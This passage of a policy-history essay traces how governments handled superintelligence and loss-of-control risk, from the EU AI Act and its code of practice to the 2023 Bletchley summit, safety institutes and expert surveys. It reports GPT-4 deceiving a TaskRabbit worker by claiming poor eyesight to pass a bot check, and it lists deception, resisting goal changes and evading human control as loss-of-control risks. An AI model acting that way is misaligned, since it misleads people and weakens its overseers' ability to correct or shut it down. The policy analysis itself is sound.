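C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trained on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well over the threshold.

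The threshold let regulators classify models that have no specific purpose, because they can estimate the computing power used to train a model without knowing what anyone will use it for. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold, and a company can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

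The AI Act mentions loss of control in a recital, as Delvaux's draft had. Recital 110 lists possible systemic risks, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals are not legally binding, but they help officials and courts interpret the articles that are.

### What the code of practice requires

The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, who had once suspected that growing complexity might stall AI research, chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risk. Marietje Schaake, by then at Stanford University, chaired the group on how companies manage such risks internally. Eight years earlier, she had tried to delete Delvaux's sentence without giving reasons, so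 it is impossible to know whether she had since changed her mind about the danger or had only disliked Delvaux's wording.

The code appeared on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security lists four systemic risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, self-improvement, the pursuit of power and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible sources of this risk. Most of these follow directly from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

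A company that signs has to work out how people might lose control of its model, test the model for the abilities and tendencies involved, and estimate the risk. It then compares that risk with limits it set in advance, and may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules. This is far more than the "regular assessments" of 2019, which were not assigned to anyone. However, each company proposes its own limits, so two companies could find the same risk and reach different decisions.

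Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused and has to show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Act's binding articles do not mention loss of control by name, so a company that has not signed the code could argue about whether it has to assess that risk at all. A company can also avoid the Act's duties for a model that it uses purely internally and never puts on the market, although an uncontrollable model could be dangerous inside the laboratory.

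With those qualifications, the European Union has reached the fifth step of the scale, a binding duty. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before that month have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules, which cover hiring, credit and policing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of those rules until as late as December 2027.

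## What changed in 2023 and what did not

In March 2023, reporters at a White House briefing laughed at a question about human extinction. By November, the British government was paying a team to test whether AI models could escape their operators' control. The scenario was still the one Good and Vinge had described, but people could now try the technology themselves, more leading scientists were worried, the public was more uneasy, and campaigners had proposals that a government could carry out. These changes came at different times, which limits how much of the shift each can explain.

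### A technology that senators could try

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. Officials could now see for themselves what AI could do, without relying on academics to tell them.

In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. Another senator, Marsha Blackburn, had asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate it, and received four arguments for and four against. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness", according to the Senate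 Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). GPT-3 could already write passable prose in 2020, but few politicians had ever used it, which supports Hawley's emphasis on awareness.

A good chatbot is weak evidence about superintelligence. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and found it could not. In one exercise, GPT-4 did get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

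Many people were already worried about AI before any of the famous warnings of 2023, while governments were doing almost nothing about it. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans were worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015. General unease about AI rose later and faster. Pew Research Center surveys found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52% in August 2023. By August people had both used the chatbots and heard months of warnings, so Pew's figures cannot separate the two effects.

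### The pause letter and a question at the White House

The first big warning was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the number later passed 31,000.

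No leading laboratory announced a pause after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. The letter's list of measures for governments was more useful. It included tracking the largest pools of computing power, building a system of audits, making developers liable for harm and paying for safety research. This gave sympathetic officials specific proposals to draft into policy. In 2016, by contrast, the institute had asked the White House for a share of the research budget, and Bostrom had called regulation premature.

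The letter's notes cite both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, the four objected that the letter spread fear about imaginary minds and neglected the people existing systems were harming.

Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the letter at a White House briefing on 30 March. Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre answered that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, already addressed a number of the letter's concerns (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). The blueprint deals with present harms, such as unsafe products, discrimination and loss of privacy. Doocy then quoted a MIRI expert's prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did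 not sound good.

Jean-Pierre and the reporters laughed. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre spoke of a "comprehensive process" five times in the exchange and then thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic" and wanted to return to an American journalist whom Russia had just detained.

The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In the passage reprinted in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, he predicted what would happen if someone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions. Doocy left out that condition, which made the prediction sound as if it were about chatbots. The Independent's report on the exchange, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), put the laughter in the headline.

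### Hinton's resignation and a sentence about extinction

In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, announced that he had left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so. His change of mind mattered to policy because in 2016 the White House had argued for waiting, citing an expert consensus that AGI was decades off.

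Hinton's position also made him hard to dismiss. The Associated Press article *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) noted that Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had all raised alarms, but that insiders' worries were attracting particular attention. Hinton had quit his job to speak more freely, so critics could not easily accuse him of advertising Google's products.

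On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Even Ray Kurzweil signed, as did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel that advised scientists to reassure the public. The statement gives no probability, date or remedy, which surely made it easier to sign. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of agreement two years earlier.

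Officials did not laugh this time. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement online and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully". When asked about it in Washington, Jean-Pierre said the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities.

The British government announced its first large sum of money, £100 million for an AI taskforce, in April, before either Hinton's warning or the statement could have influenced it. A ministerial statement reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2023) describes the taskforce's purpose as helping Britain adopt the next generation of AI. In June the government made Ian Hogarth its chair. Hogarth, an investor, had written that spring about the dangers of a race to "God-like AI". By November, according to Markson in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the stated aim was to build the first team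 inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The warnings may therefore have redirected a budget that ministers had already approved.

### Two hearings in the Senate

At the hearing on 16 May, Blumenthal read out a sentence from 2015 in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and Altman's reply was about jobs.

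Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist sitting beside Altman, pointed out that Altman's worst fear was probably not about employment and that Altman had never said what it was. Altman then said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed the statement about it.

Altman also suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of ability. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. The law firm Pillsbury lists four senators who supported creating a federal AI agency that day, three Democrats and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Marcus wanted an agency too, although he thought AGI might be 50 years away. He argued that AI already posed too many risks for existing agencies to keep track of separately.

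By the second hearing, on 25 July, Blumenthal was speaking directly about extinction. The transcript, also in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) series, shows that he had concluded the country needed a regulator. He wanted it to write rules and also fund research into countermeasures, for example against an AI that resists being turned off.

Yoshua Bengio told the senators that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within years or decades. Stuart Russell recalled Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control. He compared the warning to an email from aliens announcing their arrival, and humanity's response to an out-of-office reply. Dario Amodei of Anthropic counted loss of control among the long-term risks, but used his opening remarks to warn that within two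 or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks.

After this, Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election, because he said there was "nothing better than an election" to focus the attention of Congress. Hawley listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. The senators now worried about extinction as well as these older concerns. Congress has not created the agency or the licences.

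### What the critics said

Critics objected throughout these months. Two weeks after Hinton's resignation, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years. *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, an article by AI professors in The Conversation, called superintelligence even more speculative than AGI. A piece in Scientific American accused company labs of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators toward imaginary dangers.

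The most prominent objection was Nature's editorial of 27 June. Its editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies, encourages countries to race one another, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they concluded, in a passage that *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes.

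Price and Connelly replied that the editors could not have the expertise to rule the danger out. They also pointed out that nobody had the job of judging such warnings about AI, whereas NASA's managers had that job before the *Challenger* disaster. Their objection to the editors' certainty is fair, but it does not refute the editorial's main argument, because talk about a danger can help the wrong people even if the danger is real.

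In September the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a more detailed case, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023). O'Shaughnessy doubted that superintelligence was near. Recent progress had come from ever more data and computing power, and he thought both might become too expensive or run short. The systems still made up basic facts. Success at some tasks did not imply general intelligence, and he gave the example of self-driving cars, which had received huge investments without paying off.

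O'Shaughnessy then described three dangers for policymakers who concentrated on superintelligence:

- They might neglect harms that were certain. Altman's licensing plan, for instance, would not have covered the models his company was already selling.
- They might accept costly policies too easily, such as licences that shut out small companies, or harsher limits on selling computer chips to China.
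- They might move decisions to security bodies and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little voice.

His technical doubts have held up less well than his political ones. Developers kept adding data and computing power, and models kept improving. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). But his worry about who would be included in the discussions was justified within two months. In a session at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, governments and companies discussed how to test the most advanced models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants. It does not list China, any African country or any civil rights group, though China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all represented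 at the summit.

Brauner and Chan (2023) responded to the first danger in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* by arguing that people can discuss both kinds of risk. Price had made a similar argument in response to *Nature*.

### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

Sunak announced a new AI Safety Institute in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said the easy speech would have been about the opportunities (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). The Herald reported that he quoted the extinction statement and said humanity could completely lose control of a "super intelligence" "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He also told people that this was nothing to lose sleep over, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*.

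The summit opened on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken German codes during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). In it, they recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also wrote of "unintended issues of control", a phrase that reappeared the following year in recital 110 of the European AI Act, but did not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

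The countries resolved to cooperate but made no binding commitments. They also agreed to a scientific report on advanced AI, with Bengio leading the writing. The report's terms ruled out policy recommendations. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, this made the taskforce permanent after four months of building its team. The hiring therefore began in the summer, after the extinction statement. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and quoted Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

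Loss of control was one of the institute's four areas for testing. Its staff would check whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene. They might also track how far AI could help build more powerful AI, the first stage of Good's intelligence explosion. But the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe or decide whether a company could release one. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* notes that the United States and Singapore set up bodies of their own at about the same time.

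Two days before the summit, President Biden went further than Sunak by issuing an executive order that required companies to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold later used in the European Act. The order's definition of a dangerous model included any that could evade human control through deception.

| Official act in 2023 | Step on the scale | What limited it |
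|---|---|---|
| White House briefing, 30 March | 1, mention | The press secretary pointed to a document on present harms |
| Senate hearings, May and July | 2, assessment | The chairman reached a view, but Congress passed no law |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 3, recommendation | The countries accepted no binding duties |
| British AI Safety Institute, 2 November | 4, money or staff | Companies gave access voluntarily |
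| Biden's executive order, 30 October | 5, binding duty | A later president could cancel it alone |

### From Paris to the "Super Intelligence Force"

President Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for a successor to the Bletchley summit. The French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment. Vice President JD Vance told the other delegations, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity.

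About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the final statement. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety, then addressed the accuracy of information and transparency. This counts as a mention of safety, two levels below the Bletchley declaration. The United States and Britain did not sign, and the British government said the text did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Bengio's scientific report, which covered loss of control in detail, had appeared less than two weeks before the meeting.

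Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, though the staff kept testing AI models for loss of control. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Other lawmakers were moving in the opposite direction. The European code of practice was ready in July 2025. In September, California passed a binding law on catastrophic risk, which covers models that evade the control of their developers or users. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier.

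Members of Congress also began to talk more about superintelligence, but did not legislate on it. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, collects remarks by American politicians of both parties. One called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Another opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, refusing to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

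Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that no government had made a serious response by August 2025. They cited a policy adviser who thought most of Congress did not believe AI companies' claims to be building superintelligence. Their bar for "serious" is high because they want an international halt, and the duties in Europe do not meet it. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has gathered more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

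The American position changed several times in the autumn of 2026, a few months after Brad Sherman offered Congress his latest amendments on the subject. On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October, he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

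In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

The remarks about hoaxes and guardrails differ in tone, but both count as mentions. The task force would reach the fourth step if its staff work on keeping advanced AI under control, but its name does not show whether they will. It sits under the head of national intelligence and could just as easily work on staying ahead of China. That placement also fits O'Shaughnessy's prediction that talk of superintelligence would move AI policy into security agencies. Trump's last statement makes a binding federal duty unlikely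 while he is president.

That same November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

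The Qiushi essay is an assessment, which is the second step. Party officials read Qiushi to learn what the leadership thinks, so the essay may influence what ministries do next, but it does not require companies to test their models. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since August 2023, but they deal mainly with content, personal data and discrimination, so they do not raise China's score.

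## Which explanations fit the cases

The table compares ten occasions before 2023 on which official bodies or leading scientists considered superintelligence or loss of control, followed by three later ones. The reasons column lists only what each body wrote. "None given" means the body moved on without explaining why.

| Case | Who raised the subject | Who judged it | Main reason given for low priority | Highest step |
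|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nanotechnology law, 2003 | Brad Sherman, a congressman | Congress, then reviewers chosen for their knowledge of nanotechnology | None given | 5, but with no specific task |
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Kurzweil's followers and the press | 25 AI researchers | Radical outcomes unlikely | Not a government body (its advice resembled step 3) |
| House of Commons committee, 2016 | Oxford and Cambridge institutes | MPs | None given | 1, or 3 on a generous reading |
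| White House report, 2016 | Industry leaders and research institutes | Officials from across the government | AGI decades away, and the same policies either way | 3 |
| European Parliament resolution, 2017 | Mady Delvaux, a member | Other members | None given | 3 |
| California resolution, 2018 | Signatories of the Asilomar principles | State legislators | None (they endorsed the principles) | 3 |
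| House of Lords committee, 2018 | Cambridge researchers and other witnesses | Peers | "Little to no progress" towards AGI | 2 |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Thomas Metzinger and other members | 52 appointed experts | Many members thought the examples "unrealistic" | 3 |
| US security commission, 2021 | The commissioners | The commissioners | None given | 3 |
| British AI strategy, 2021 | The government | The government | None (it called the risk serious) | 3, with a weak case for 4 |
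| British AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Scientists, company heads and campaigners | Ministers | Not a low priority | 4 |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Scientists, company heads and campaigners | The White House | Not a low priority | 5 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | National governments and campaigners | EU negotiators | Not a low priority | 5 |

Only four of the ten earlier bodies gave a reason, and all four said the danger was distant, unlikely or unrealistic. The White House added that the right policies were almost the same either way. None of the ten wrote that it feared ridicule, that victims of present harms had a better claim on its time, or that an industry had objected. Researchers infer those causes from how officials behaved. They may be right, because official bodies sometimes give the reason that is easiest to write down.

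### What AI researchers expected

If officials did little because experts thought AGI was distant, we should find that experts did think so, and that officials paid more attention when experts began predicting it would arrive sooner.

The 2009 panel's scepticism was normal for the field, judging by two earlier polls described in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The British AI pioneer Donald Michie published the first in 1973. About half of the computer scientists who answered its question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. The second polled 123 people at a Dartmouth College conference in 2006. Of these, 41% thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

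Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They sent it to people who had attended conferences the two had organised or hosted, to a Greek AI association and to the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 people who replied were leading experts. Another 72 came from a conference on AGI, a specialty that attracts people who think AGI is feasible.

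Katja Grace and colleagues used a broader sample for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), writing to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results. Another team asked similar questions in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

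| Survey | People asked | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 549 people in four groups | 170 (31%) | 2040 (2050 for the most-cited authors) |
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2,652 authors from two conferences | 524 (20%), of which 296 counted for the forecasts | 2060 |
| 2022 | Authors from two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 |
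| 2023 | Authors from six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 |

The dates are not strictly comparable, because Grace's team used a stricter standard, asking when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Wording also had a large effect. In 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Officials could have quoted the same survey to support either a near date or a distant one.

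The White House described expert opinion roughly correctly when it said in 2016 that AGI was at least decades away, since the survey it cited had a median of 2040. But two of Obama's senior officials went further and called human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, which means by 2036. The median answers in that survey were a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those two points gives the chance by 2036:

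10% + 40% × (2036 − 2022) / (2040 − 2022) ≈ 41%

The most-cited authors were more cautious, giving a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050, but the same method still gives about 28%. Both estimates are crude, but neither is low enough to count as "very unlikely".

A smaller survey from September 2016 gave more support to the officials' view. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked 193 Fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a figure that included anyone who expected it in 30 years. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked only about the date, so the survey did not show whether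 the Fellows thought superintelligence was dangerous.

Other surveys did ask about danger. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited researchers gave an average 8% chance that human-level machines would eventually lead to an existential catastrophe, and the whole sample gave 18%. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. Officials who trusted these researchers about when human-level machines would arrive also had some reason to trust them about the risk.

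Official attention did not closely follow forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive. Congress mentioned superhuman AI in a 2003 law after witnesses had told it that such AI was 25 to 45 years away. Researchers' forecast date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, yet in 2021 the British government said it took the risk from non-aligned AGI seriously. In 2023 governments acted and the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, but researchers answered that year's survey in the autumn, after Britain had announced its first £100 million in funding. Researchers and governments were probably reacting to the same chatbots.

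The researchers' other answers changed less. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Respondents' average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, though the later survey covered more conferences. Governments became alarmed in 2023, when researchers expected advanced AI sooner than before but did not think it more dangerous.

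### How recent forecasts scored

Nobody can score forecasts for 2060 yet, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of shorter-term predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months typically took between six and 18 months.

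The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about 28 years before that date. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

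Forecasters have also been right about some things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

The errors show that AI can reach milestones earlier than experts expect, so relying on their dates to decide when to start work is risky. The errors are weaker evidence against the officials of 2016 and 2018, because the people Todd scored made their forecasts in 2024 or later and could extrapolate from several years of progress in language models. The errors also concern only how fast AI improves, and a machine that proves theorems earlier than forecast may still be easy to switch off.

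### Ridicule and standing

Many participants blamed science fiction for the lack of attention. If they were right, policymakers should have paid more attention to the same warning when it came from more respected people.

Amnon Eden, who co-edited the book of essays that reprinted the 2009 panel's report, told policymakers in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that critics kept attacking the plots of films instead of the arguments. Films showed machines that hated people, while serious writers feared machines that were indifferent to them. Eden also thought the word "singularity" had done harm, because people used it for both the danger Vinge described and the future Kurzweil promised. He complained that an American think tank had called Musk and Hawking luddites. Eden was defending his own field, however. He reported that nobody at his conference sessions thought the risks should be ignored,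 but those people had chosen to attend.

The best evidence for his view comes from the White House briefing room. In March 2023 the press secretary laughed at Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction. Two months later, she answered seriously when asked about the extinction statement signed by leading scientists and company heads. The statement made no prediction, but it concerned much the same scenario, and ChatGPT had been public for months on both occasions.

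Less than two weeks after the statement appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that scientists and experts had called on the world to act and that "we must take those warnings seriously". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that he presented one group's view as the view of experts in general. Fisher and Severini argue that much of the disagreement about AGI comes from beliefs about history, such as whether technology tends to advance exponentially, a question on which computer scientists have no special authority.

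Warnings from people with high standing did not always move policymakers. MPs quoted Stephen Hawking in 2016 but did not say whether they agreed with him. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had been speaking publicly about the danger for years before governments acted. Sherman, a lawyer and accountant, had no standing in AI, but he got his clause into law while colleagues were dismissing other fears about nanotechnology as science fiction. The ridicule did not end in 2023. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that policy circles often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy.

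Silly films about a risk do not prevent governments from acting on it, as the response to asteroids shows. In 1998 Hollywood released two blockbusters about objects on course to hit Earth, and that year NASA opened an office to track such objects. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide. Unlike superintelligence, however, asteroids were already there for astronomers to count and track, and in 1994 people had watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter.

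### What officials could have done

Another explanation is that even officials who believed in superintelligence could do nothing about it. The computer scientist Michael Littman said that studying the safety of AGI before understanding AGI was like "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who collected many such arguments to rebut them, compared waiting to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. They also pointed out that researchers had already published much safety work without an AGI to test it on.

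Littman's comparison works well for regulation. A law on superintelligence in 2016 would have had no product to cover, and Bostrom himself opposed such a law. Most of the high scores in the table came after people had found something specific to regulate. European negotiators, for example, could set a threshold for computing power.

But officials also received requests that would have cost little and required no regulation. Bostrom listed four research problems in 2016, MIRI asked for technical work to begin, and Huw Price wanted a small standing body. The political scientist Theodore Lowi called policies "distributive" if they pay for a specific project, such as a dam or research grants, from general taxation. Perry and Uuk (2019) applied his categories to AI in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*. Distributive policies are usually among the easiest to pass, because the people who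 benefit care about them and the cost to everyone else is too small to notice. The White House praised safety research but gave it no budget, so a lack of feasible options cannot be the whole explanation.

### Victims and organised advocates

People harmed by existing systems could testify, sue and vote, and by the late 2010s they had organisations behind them. Superintelligence had no victims who could do the same. This explains a good deal about the laws that passed. The Dutch parents helped bring down a government, and Joy Buolamwini's test gave city councils a reason to ban a product.

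The timing fits less well, because superintelligence got just as little attention before those organisations existed. In 2003 and 2009, no large movement against biased algorithms was competing with it. Congress turned to the safety of nanoparticles, which had no known victims, and the AAAI panel's other topics were mostly problems its own members had thought of. Present harms explain what filled the agenda after about 2016, but not why superintelligence had been so low on it for the previous thirteen years.

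Attention to both causes rose in 2023 and 2024, which also suggests that they did not compete strongly. Biden's order and the European AI Act both cover discrimination as well as the most powerful models. In survey experiments on the distraction argument, reading about extinction did not consistently make people care less about present harms.

### Whom doubt served

Seth Baum, who directs a research institute on global catastrophic risk, asked in a 2018 paper whether people might use doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which people use to understand the subject better, from politicised scepticism, which they use for some other purpose. His main example was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s spread the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, and argued that the government should therefore not regulate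 smoking. Oil and chemical companies later did much the same.

Baum saw two possible motives in AI. Companies might want to avoid regulation, and researchers might want to protect their field's reputation and funding. Early AI researchers promised too much, and the British government cut its support for AI after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. A researcher who remembers those cuts has reason to dislike talk of superintelligence, even if the argument for it is sound, because disappointment could end another boom.

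He thought such a campaign could be unusually effective. Most of the people who can judge whether superintelligence is dangerous are the ones who would build it, as if tobacco farmers were the main experts on cancer. The question is also hard to settle by experiment, and some of the companies involved run the platforms where people get their news.

But Baum found only hints that this was happening. The sceptics ran no advertising campaigns, and only two of the 45 AGI projects in an earlier survey dismissed the risks. Baum's examples of sceptical executives were Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company. Schmidt later chaired the security commission, whose report had little on general AI. That is suggestive but weak evidence about his motives. In 2025, according to Todd, he was one of the few people to predict AI's successes in mathematics, so he was hardly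 a committed sceptic by then.

Of the earlier cases, the US Chamber of Commerce fits best, since it mocked "rogue AI" in 2016 while arguing against new rules. In its submission that year, AAAI warned the government not to curtail research because of false perceptions, which fits the second motive. But nobody was seriously proposing to regulate superintelligence in 2016, so companies had little reason to pay for doubt about it. The AAAI members may simply have believed what they wrote, which was a common view in their field.

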